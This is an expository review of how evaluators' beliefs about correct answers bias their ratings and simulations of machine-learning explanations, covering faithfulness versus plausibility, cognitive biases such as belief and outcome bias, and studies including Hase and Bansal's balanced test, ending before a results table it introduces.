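# How Evaluators' Expectations About Correct Answers Distort Judgements of Model Explanations

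## What evaluators are asked to judge, and what they already know

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels text as positive or negative. Suppose one labels a film review positive, and a display highlights the word "superb" as the reason. A researcher asks a rater whether the highlight is a good explanation. The rater has read the review, already thinks it positive, and would have picked out "superb" herself, so she approves. Her approval shows that the highlight agrees with her own reading, but not that the classifier relied on "superb". She would also have approved if it had relied on the length of the review or the name of the director.

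Modern machine-learning models contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a model gave a particular output. Researchers therefore build methods that produce explanations, then ask people, or sometimes other language models, whether the explanations are good or whether they expose a mistake. These evaluators usually know the task, often know the right answer, and in a safety test may know that somebody has hidden a defect in the model.

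An explanation here is any account offered of why a model gave an output. Highlighted inputs, also called heat-maps, score each word of the input by how much it supposedly mattered. Written rationales give the reason in ordinary sentences. Other explanations describe a component inside the model, such as a unit said to become active when a text contains praise.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

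Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to the person judging it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised language processing researchers for sometimes conflating the two and mostly not saying which one they wanted. Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. This may be most harmful when the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

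Developers can easily produce written rationales that people find sensible but that may not reflect what the model did. They can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to the model, but nothing in that training ties the generator's sentences to the model's behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. An evaluator who needs an explanation does not understand the model well enough to check the explanation against it. She can only compare the explanation with her own idea of a good reason, which measures plausibility. They apply the same argument to tests that use "gold labels", the correct answers that people attach to a dataset. A faithful explanation of a wrong output has to describe how the model went wrong, but these tests reward explanations that match what the model should have done.

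They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. A heat-map could highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the heat-map would misrepresent the model's reasoning every time. It would even help someone predict the model's output in a two-label task. A reader who can see that a review is positive, and who has learned that highlighted punctuation signals an error, can infer that the model labelled the review negative.

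The claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is too strong when someone has deliberately built the model's mechanism. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a reading-comprehension model to answer each question with the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs. A person who knows that rule can check an explanation against it. The claim still holds for the rater in the opening example, because she has no such rule to check against.

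Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called erasure that can provide evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. An evaluator deletes "superb" from the review and checks whether the classifier changes its label. The result does not depend on what anyone thinks of the word, although the test assumes that words contribute more or less independently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same standard to a newer kind of explanation, text descriptions of what happens inside a model. It requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, and it points to methods whose explanations stay the same when the model's weights are randomised. Such methods cannot be explaining anything about the model. Both papers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so an explanation may be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

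Plausibility is still worth measuring if the aim is an explanation people can follow. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 follow-up) defines it as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, correct or not, and concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

### Four jobs for an evaluator

Rating is the simplest task. The evaluator sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and scores the explanation. There is no answer key, so a study can report which method evaluators preferred but can't determine from the ratings alone whether that preference was justified.

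In forward simulation, an evaluator sees the input, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The prediction can then be scored against what the model actually produced. The test is based on the idea that someone who can reproduce a model's behaviour understands why the model behaves that way. But if the model is usually right, an evaluator can often score well by ignoring the explanation and giving the correct answer.

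In some studies, evaluators see explanations from two models side by side, for the same input, and choose the model they expect to perform better on new data. This resembles a real decision about which system to deploy. González and colleagues object that earlier comparisons paired a model that matched human intuition with one that plainly did not, which makes the choice easy for anyone with ordinary beliefs about the task.

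Spotting errors is the task closest to everyday use. In one study in González's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing*, users read or heard a question-answering system's explanation and decided whether to trust its answer or discard it. The prior knowledge that matters most in this task is the right answer, because users who already know it don't need the explanation, while users who have no idea of it must rely on the explanation entirely.

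### What evaluators may know

It helps to keep apart several things that "knowing the answer" can cover.

Knowing the task means knowing what the model is for. Our rater knows that the classifier predicts sentiment, and this alone makes "superb" look like a good highlight and "director" a bad one. Such knowledge can also mislead evaluators. People who mistook González and colleagues' rule-following model for an ordinary question-answering system misunderstood what it was doing.

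Evaluators can understand a task without knowing the right answer. Most people understand how to answer a question about a passage, but few could say offhand when the Latin form of "Norman" first appeared in writing. The right answer is also distinct from the model output, which is whatever the model said. When the model is right, the two are the same, so nobody can tell from a correct prediction which of them the evaluator had in mind.

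Evaluators may know which model or method produced an explanation, and this may affect how much they trust it. They may also know whether the model has a flaw, since researchers who test auditing methods often train one into a model deliberately. Unlike an auditor of an ordinary model, an auditor who knows that a flaw exists has a reason to keep searching and to read an odd explanation as a clue.

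### The psychology behind the problem

Psychologists had studied most of these difficulties long before people were asked to rate heat-maps. The closest parallel is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed necessarily from short passages. One of the arguments was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises could hold even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes.

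The students' answers, averaged over several topics, show the pull of belief. These are the percentages of conclusions they accepted:

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

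In the first experiment, when students believed an argument's conclusion, its validity made no difference to whether they accepted it. The instructions in the third experiment stressed logical necessity, but students still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions two thirds of the time. One explanation Evans and colleagues offer is that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the reasoning only when they disagree.

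If we treat a model's output as the conclusion and its explanation as the argument, belief bias predicts that raters will accept bad explanations of correct outputs and reject faithful explanations of wrong ones. They will mostly scrutinise outputs that look wrong. If anything, raters should do worse than students judging syllogisms, because they can't tell from a highlight whether it is faithful, whereas the text of a syllogism is enough to work out whether it is valid. González and colleagues add that time pressure strengthens belief bias and that crowd workers have a strong incentive to hurry.

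Confirmation bias concerns the evidence people look for. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Wason asked 29 young adults to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. He told them that 2-4-6 fitted the rule, and they then proposed sets of their own. The rule was that the numbers increase, so someone who suspected "goes up by two" and tried only sets like 8-10-12 would always be told "yes". Only six people reached the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Critics have since pointed out that people may try examples that fit their hypothesis without wishing to confirm it. Whatever the motive, an auditor who thinks that a unit detects praise, and tests it only on sentences of praise, will see it respond each time and won't discover that it responds to any adjective.

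Prior belief also affects how closely people examine evidence. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. A rater who dislikes an output is therefore likely to find more faults in its explanation, even if the explanation is no worse than others.

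Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more likely after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. For some readers, the passage ended with a sentence reporting one of the four as fact. Among English-speaking students, the average probability given to a British victory was 34% when no outcome was reported and 57% when the passage reported that victory. Across all the passages, the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses seemed important to readers who thought the British had won, but much less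 so to those who thought they had lost. In a further experiment, people asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

This suggests that an evaluator who learns that the model erred will find the error obvious in the explanation's highlighted words and believe that she would have caught it. However, FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the original experiment, with 890 people and a moderate effect, and two failed ones.

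Outcome bias, the direct effect of a result on how people rate a decision, separate from any effect on how probable they think the result was, has held up better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision 0.85 on average if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The experiment had only 20 students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and found a larger effect, which persisted among those who said that outcomes should not count.

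Evaluators will probably score the same explanation higher when the model turns out to be right. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A wrong output may likewise be fair evidence that the model's process was poor, but it is not evidence that the explanation misdescribes that process.

The curse of knowledge arises when someone who knows more has to predict the judgement of someone who knows less. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, express it as a weighted average:

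predicted judgement = *w* × (what the informed person believes) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed person believes)

The value of *w* ranges from 0, where the informed person sets her extra knowledge aside completely, to 1, where she assumes that everyone shares it. Suppose newcomers think it 30% likely that a model has a flaw, and an auditor knows for certain that it does. If her *w* is one half, she will expect the newcomers to say 65%. In the experiment, students who had seen companies' actual earnings guessed what other students had forecast without seeing those earnings, and their guesses leaned towards the real figures. Paying them for accuracy did not remove the bias, and telling them the correct answer after each guess did not reduce it. Trading in a market cut it by about half.

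Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, used a task much closer to hunting for a flaw. Students watched two nearly identical pictures alternate on a screen, and 20% found the difference. Students who had not been given the answer guessed that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it, while those who had it in writing guessed 58%. When the experimenters offered the answer in exchange for a 50-cent bonus, 19 of 66 students took it, and none of the 19 guessed well enough to earn anything. Someone who has planted a flaw in a model, or has read the report on it, is likely to overestimate how easily others will find it and how clearly an explanation reveals it.

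Extra knowledge does not always distort judgement. Loewenstein and colleagues note that learning the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict whether others will know it, because a surprising answer is a sign of a hard question. Learning the answer misleads people when a puzzle's solution looks obvious once they have seen it, and a hidden flaw in a model is probably more like that kind of puzzle.

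## Rating an explanation by comparing it with one's own

The rater who approved of "superb" already had her own word in mind and compared the highlighted word with it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) expressed this kind of comparison as a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* and tested it on pictures.

### A formula for the comparison

When we know nothing about another person's beliefs, we tend to assume that they resemble ours. Yang and colleagues propose that people do the same with an AI system, so before seeing any explanation, they expect it to decide as they would. According to the theory, when people then see a heat-map of the picture, they imagine the map they would draw to justify each possible label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose imagined map looks most like the real one.

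Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two steps:

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ [p(*e* | *c′*, *x*) × P(*c′* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the picture, *e* is the heat-map and *c* is a label the AI may have chosen. P(*c* | *x*) is how likely the person thought it was, before seeing the map, that the AI had chosen *c*, and P(*c* | *e*, *x*) is how likely she thinks it is afterwards. p(*e* | *c*, *x*) is how readily she would have given that map herself as a reason for *c*. The sum is over all the available labels, *c′*, so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

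How readily she would have given the map depends on how similar it is to her own:

p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

The similarity, sim, compares the heat-map with the one people draw for label *c*. It is the sum of the two maps' pixel-by-pixel products, divided by the square root of each map's sum of squares. It equals 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The positive number λ sets how quickly the term shrinks as the maps grow less alike, and it is the only number Yang and colleagues fitted to their data. They took the exponential shape from the psychologist Shepard's law of generalisation, in which people's tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the two.

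Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and the AI has labelled it either "toaster" or "quill". Divide the picture into four parts. People would mark the first two parts for "toaster", (1, 1, 0, 0), and the last two for "quill", (0, 0, 1, 1). The heat-map marks the last three, (0, 1, 1, 1). Its similarity is 1 ÷ (√3 × √2) = 0.41 to the toaster map and 2 ÷ (√3 × √2) = 0.82 to the quill map. If λ is 4, the formula gives 0.38 for "toaster" and 1.92 for "quill", which can exceed 1 because these are densities. Someone who at first thought "quill" was 25% likely now thinks it is 63% likely, because (0.25 × 1.92) ÷ (0.25 × 1.92 + 0.75 × 0.38) = 0.63.

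Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 pictures, 59 of which a standard image classifier had mislabelled. Participants saw each picture with two labels, one of them true, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. One group of 41 people saw no explanation, and another of 46 saw heat-maps. Other people drew the regions they considered important for each label, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the false ones. The researchers used these drawings as the imagined maps.

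Without heat-maps, participants expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the pictures. They correctly predicted its label for about 86% of the pictures it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Heat-maps raised their accuracy to about 47% on the pictures it got wrong and slightly lowered it, to 83%, on those it got right.

All six preregistered hypotheses held. The formula predicted people's answers better than a version that ignored the heat-map, a version that measured likeness by raw pixel differences, and a version without the steady fall that Shepard described. Across pictures, the formula's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.86. That figure was not part of the preregistered analysis, and it makes the theory look better than it should because the formula starts from the answers of the group without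 heat-maps, and a picture that is easy without a map usually stays easy with one. The formula's advantage over the version that ignored the map is better evidence, but it was modest, with a difference of 0.014 in mean squared error (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024).

These participants predicted outputs and never rated an explanation, so the theory supports a claim about ratings only indirectly. But some rating studies explicitly have evaluators compare an explanation with their own. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues had 24 annotators score explanations of image classifiers on six questions. The first was whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class, so an explanation can score high on it by resembling the annotator's own, regardless of what the classifier relied on.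 Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict such scores, so that developers could use it instead of people. They recommend reading the scores alongside separate measures of faithfulness.

### Highlights for right and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared ratings of human-made and machine-made highlights. Forty people answered questions about short passages and justified their answers, either by highlighting words or in writing. BERT, a language model, answered questions from the same dataset, and two methods produced highlights for its answers. One, integrated gradients, changes a blank input step by step into the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way. The machine highlights looked scattered and overlapped little with the human ones, so the researchers showed only the top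 15 words, about as many as people had marked.

Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Each participant saw one type of explanation or none, and every group had at least 15 people. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them.

The human highlights could not have been faithful to BERT, because the people who made them were justifying their own answers. Participants still found them more helpful than integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. A control that highlighted the answer in the passage did about as well as the human highlights. Participants rated the quality of human highlights reliably higher than that of integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues infer that people agree on which words support a correct answer and give high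 ratings to highlights that match.

The evidence for this result is suggestive but weak, because the groups were small and the interaction between answer and explanation type was significant for quality but not for helpfulness or mental effort in the main analysis. The evidence for an effect of answer correctness is much stronger. Participants rated explanations of correct answers as better, more helpful and requiring less mental effort, whether the explanations were highlights or text. For highlights, explanation type had no detectable overall effect on rated quality.

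Higher ratings did not go with better decisions. People who saw integrated gradients judged 97 of 120 answers correctly, against 92 of 128 for people who saw human highlights, though the differences between groups were not significant. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse. Half of the answers were wrong, so distrusting the model helped more than it would have if the model were more accurate.

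Pafla and colleagues admit to the same bias. When they reviewed the machine highlights before the study, they thought highly of those that marked the words they would have marked themselves and were "disappointed and frustrated" by the others. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". Bias among researchers matters because they often decide which methods and examples other people see.

Participants may have liked the human-made highlights without sensing that a person had made them. In *A Turing Test for Transparency*, Biessmann and Treu (2021) showed 133 crowd workers film reviews with three words highlighted and asked whether a person or a program had chosen the words. The workers were right 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Like people, the program often picked words such as "brilliant" and "awful". On a task like that, raters may find human and machine highlights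 equally good even if only one of them describes the model.

### How an explanation changes the rating of an output

An explanation can also affect how people judge the output. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed people handwritten digits with a classifier's labels and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each label was correct. Some participants also saw the three most similar examples from the classifier's training data. For example, a 6 that the classifier had labelled as a 0 might appear next to three badly written zeros that looked like sixes. The other participants saw three unrelated digits.

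In an experiment with 165 people, wrong labels received an average rating of 1.82 with an explanation and 1.62 without one. In a second experiment, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Explanations made no reliable difference to the ratings of correct labels, but these were already about 4.7 and had little room to rise.

Almost anyone can read a digit, and the average ratings for wrong labels all stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the explanations did not persuade many people that a 6 was a 0. Perhaps participants gave some credit for an understandable mistake. Ford and colleagues similarly suggest that the examples show a classifier working consistently from mislabelled data. If participants were forgiving understandable mistakes, explanations should also have raised their ratings of how reasonable the wrong labels were, but they did not reliably do so. Ford and colleagues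 suspect that people understood "reasonable" in too many different ways for the question to be of much use.

Written arguments can have a similar effect. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people read a language model's arguments for various answers, then rated how plausible the answers were. The arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones. Ratings of right answers may have dropped because arguing that an obvious fact is plausible can suggest to readers that it is only plausible.

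### Ratings of written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text seems to explain how the model reached its answer, but readers are poor at telling which parts mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in such a text had influenced later ones, and used counterfactual measurements of the model to determine the correct answers. People scored 29%, compared with 25% for guessing. Ratings of written reasoning are therefore unlikely to measure faithfulness, and the reader's opinion of the final answer could easily affect them.

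For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's response, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the response justified its answer well. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Half of the responses gave the wrong answer. These were the average ratings:

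| What the response contained | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Answer and links to sources | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Answer and explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When people had only the explanation to judge by, they rated justifications of right and wrong answers the same. When the response included links, they rated justifications of wrong answers lower. Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of these cases, but 45 of them wrote that they had overruled the model when the sources contradicted it. Some people may have lowered their ratings because they had learned the right answer, and others because they noticed that the sources did not support the response, which is a real fault in a justification.

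*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study of 125 people who had finished high school but mostly could not solve the hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems they were given. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and then rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants who saw the model's full written reasoning judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that the answers were actually correct about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. The helpfulness ratings therefore depended far more on whether people believed the answer than on whether it was correct.

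We can't tell from this whether good reasoning persuaded people that the answer was right, or whether people who had just decided it was right rated the reasoning more kindly. The ratings do show how little people can tell about where an explanation comes from. People most often rated explanations "helpful" (83%) when a different model had written them afterwards to argue for the answer. The reasoning that the first model had actually produced got 56.5%, the lowest share of any type.

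None of these studies told some raters the right answer and withheld it from others, so none isolates the effect of disclosure on ratings of written reasoning. Researchers also differ in whether they let raters see the answer. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators labelled reasoning texts without seeing the final answer or knowing whether it was correct. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector had the correct answer while checking texts in which an AI judge had found no mistakes. An inspector who can see that the final answer is right has less reason to search for a bad step in the reasoning.

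### Knowing the answer and assuming it

A rater may know the correct answer or may assume that the model is right. Studies often mix these two cases, even though the two should lead to opposite mistakes when the model is wrong.

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example did call the toaster a quill. A rater who recognises the toaster will probably compare the heat-map with the one she would draw for a toaster and find a similarity of 0.41. A rater who can't make out the picture and accepts the classifier's label will compare the same map with one for a quill and find 0.82. The first rater may reject a faithful explanation because it fits the wrong answer, and the second may accept an unfaithful one for the same reason. This extends the theory beyond what Yang and colleagues tested, but it fits the results so far. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*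 mostly could not know the answers, and they rated explanations of right and wrong answers similarly until they had sources.

Pafla and colleagues' participants belong to both groups. They could check each answer against the passage, but they still accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers. Nearly half of the "wrong answer" cases therefore involved people who thought the answer was right. To separate the groups, researchers have to record both whether the answer was correct and whether the rater thought it was.

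Assuming that the model is right can be reasonable. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues more generally that people who interpret evidence in line with their existing views may be updating their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If a model has been right 95 times out of 100, a rater has good reason to trust its next answer even if its explanation looks odd. But her rating then mostly reflects the model's record, so the researcher learns little about the explanation.

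### Whether correct outputs come with better explanations

Raters may prefer explanations of correct outputs because those explanations really are better. A model that relies on the relevant words will tend to get the answer right, and a written argument for a false answer usually has to go wrong somewhere. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations of right answers did. Participants rated the contradictory explanations lower than the consistent ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the American law school admission test corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a language model's explanations and 27.5% when they saw only its answers, so the explanations must have contained some signs of error.

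Correctness is an unreliable guide to the quality of reasoning, although the reply is right about some explanations. Models sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or the wrong answer through good reasoning, as *VERIFY* (2025) found with visual puzzles. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gave models the correct answer in advance, which generally did not improve their written reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it made the reasoning worse for all four models tested.

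The reply is also more convincing for judging whether reasoning is sound than for judging whether an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output has to include the error that produced it.

An experiment could separate an explanation's quality from the effect of raters' beliefs by showing the same outputs and explanations to two groups, only one of which knows the right answers. The questions would have to be too hard for the other group to work out. If informed raters give lower marks than uninformed ones to the same explanation of a wrong output, the difference must come from what they know. If uninformed raters still prefer explanations of correct outputs, those explanations probably look better on their own merits. The ratings of 5.52 and 5.51 suggest that they may not, but that study used questions where people already found the wrong answers more believable,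 which could have hidden a real difference.

That experiment would not show whether the better-looking explanations are faithful. Pafla and colleagues recommend a factorial design that pairs both good and bad explanations with both right and wrong outputs. Researchers would have to decide which explanations are good without asking the raters, for example by using the erasure test. If the explanations are written arguments, good ones can't be paired with wrong outputs, because a valid argument from true premises can't reach a false conclusion, but an explanation of a wrong output can still be faithful.

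*Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes close to this design in a clinical setting, with separate scores for the correctness of the AI's advice and of its explanation. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. This result is about decisions rather than ratings, and explanations that are correct about the case may not be faithful to the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) criticises earlier experiments that varied the correctness of explanations for comparing correct explanations only with deliberately misleading ones, and for using image tasks where people's own intuition can make up for a poor explanation.

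## Knowing the task: how people predict a model without using its explanation

Evaluators can score well on forward simulation by ignoring the explanation and giving the right answer. For simple tasks, a formula gives the score they can get this way. Forward simulation may therefore not avoid the trouble with ratings, even though nobody has to say whether an explanation is good.

### What guessing the right answer can score

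Take a task with two labels. A participant would label a fraction *a* of the items correctly, and the model labels a fraction *m* correctly. She ignores the explanation and always gives her own answer. She matches the model when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to choose. If their errors are independent, so that the items the model gets wrong are no harder for her than any others, she matches it at this rate:

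agreement = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same formula for how often two observers will be right or wrong together by chance. If the participant and the model are each right 90% of the time, this chance rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A researcher could show her a sham explanation, such as randomly highlighted words, and still find that she predicts the model's answer correctly 82% of the time.

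Her score also depends on the model's accuracy. She would match 66% of the outputs of a model that is right 70% of the time, and 86% if the model is right 95% of the time. An explanation method can therefore look better just because the model it was tested on is more accurate. With more than two labels, the second term shrinks because two wrong answers can differ, but that term is already tiny for an accurate model.

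One remedy is to pick test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. Then *m* is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.50, whatever the value of *a*. Using only the model's errors would work less well, because our participant would score 10% at first but could score 90% by reversing all her answers once she noticed the pattern.

If a model is right on most test items, participants can predict its answers from their own beliefs about what is correct, which can make a bad explanation look good. Balancing the test set between the model's right and wrong answers removes this advantage, but participants may still rely on their beliefs. A participant who always predicts that the model will give the right answer will score 50% whether the explanation is perfect or worthless, so a balanced test can hide a good explanation.

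It therefore helps to score every response twice, once against the model's output and once against the right answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this for explanations of a model that identifies birds. Participants who name the bird correctly may still fail to predict the model's mistake, and others may predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

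The formula assumes independent errors, which is often doubtful. A sarcastic film review may fool both the classifier and the reader. Geirhos and colleagues measure this overlap with a number called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here "agreement" means being right or wrong on the same items. Kappa is 0 if two observers' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 if the observers always succeed and fail together. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on three kinds of altered pictures and found kappa values close to zero for two of them. *LAION-C* (2025), a later benchmark for vision models, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

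If κ is 0.3 for our participant and her model, and each is still right 90% of the time, her agreement with the model rises from 82% to 87.4%. More importantly, she makes the same mistake on 37% of the items the model gets wrong, up from 10%, and is right on 93% of those it gets right. On a balanced test set she would score 65%, the average of 37% and 93%, again without looking at an explanation.

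Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which used language models in place of human participants. The language models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers on balanced test sets. Some prompts contained only a task description and the label names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. With these prompts, the predictions still matched more than 70% of the outputs on several datasets, which requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

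The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. One method described the label "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave "scholarship" and "professor", which counted against the label. Both methods led to an average score of 71.2% on this set of biographies. These figures may not carry over to human participants, because Poché and colleagues used fairly small language models, which probably share more mistakes with a text classifier than people do.

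### Highlights on correct and wrong outputs

Separating the items a model got right from those it got wrong shows how much people rely on their own reading. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports results this way for two neural classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other labelled newsgroup posts as coming from a forum on Christianity or one on atheism. Crowd workers saw texts with highlighted words and guessed the classifier's label, making 15,300 judgements in all.

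The table compares ten randomly chosen words with the ten words whose individual deletion most reduced the classifier's confidence. It gives the percentage of guesses that matched the model output, averaged over the two labels.

| Highlighted words | Reviews, output correct | Reviews, output wrong | Posts, output correct | Posts, output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57 | 47 | 66 | 51 |
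| Chosen by deletion | 92 | 81 | 73 | 74 |

For the newsgroup posts, the real highlights look barely better than random ones when the classifier was right, and much better when it was wrong. The contrast is sharper for one of the two forums. When the classifier labelled that forum's posts correctly, workers' answers matched its output 66.4% of the time with random highlights and 65.2% with real ones. When it mislabelled them, the match rate was 51.4% with random highlights and 75.4% with real ones. Researchers who tested only correct outputs could have concluded that the real highlights were useless.

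Nguyen also compared the guesses with the results of an erasure test, which measured how far the classifier's confidence fell when the highlighted words were deleted. If forward simulation measures faithfulness, people should predict best when the highlights do well on this test. For film reviews, the correlation between the two was about 0.15 when the output was correct, and 0.29 or 0.37, depending on the label, when it was wrong. So the predictions tracked faithfulness better when people could not get the answer just by reading the review themselves.

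González and colleagues argue that Nguyen's workers probably relied exclusively on prior beliefs, because they had no training phase in which to learn how the model behaves. Nguyen's results don't support so strong a claim. Workers who gave only their own opinion of a film review would have missed most of the classifier's errors, whatever the highlights, but the workers who saw real highlights matched 81% of those errors. Workers also did worse as Nguyen replaced more of the highlighted words with random ones.

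One review began by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, then said his film was disappointing. The classifier wrongly labelled it positive, and the words "funniest" and "hilarious" were important to that output. Anyone who reads only those two highlighted words will guess "positive". The guess matches the classifier's label, but it reveals little about what the person learned from the highlights or whether they could predict the label for another review.

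Task knowledge could also override an informative explanation. The classifier assigned one email from the atheism forum to Christianity, and the highlights included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a few words changed the label, so the highlights had identified something the classifier used. The workers could see from the text that the email was about atheism, and they guessed atheism as the label.

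### Hase and Bansal's balanced test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to address several of these problems together. They balanced the test items, required participants to predict every one, and removed the explanations from the items being predicted, so that a highlighted word such as "hilarious" could not reveal the model's answer. They also measured how well each person predicted the model before seeing any explanations.

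The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and people in census records as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new items again.

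In a counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited version of an item. They saw the original item, its right answer and the model's original output, and made their prediction first without an explanation of that output and then with one. The edit changed the output half the time, so always predicting the original output would also have been right 50% of the time.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with a different kind and the other set of data. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum whose weights estimate how much each word or feature mattered. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the output, and the prototype method shows a similar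 example that the model treats as typical of the label. The fifth kind, a composite, combined the other four.

The first row gives the average percentage correct without explanations, and the other rows give the change in percentage points after explanations were given. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

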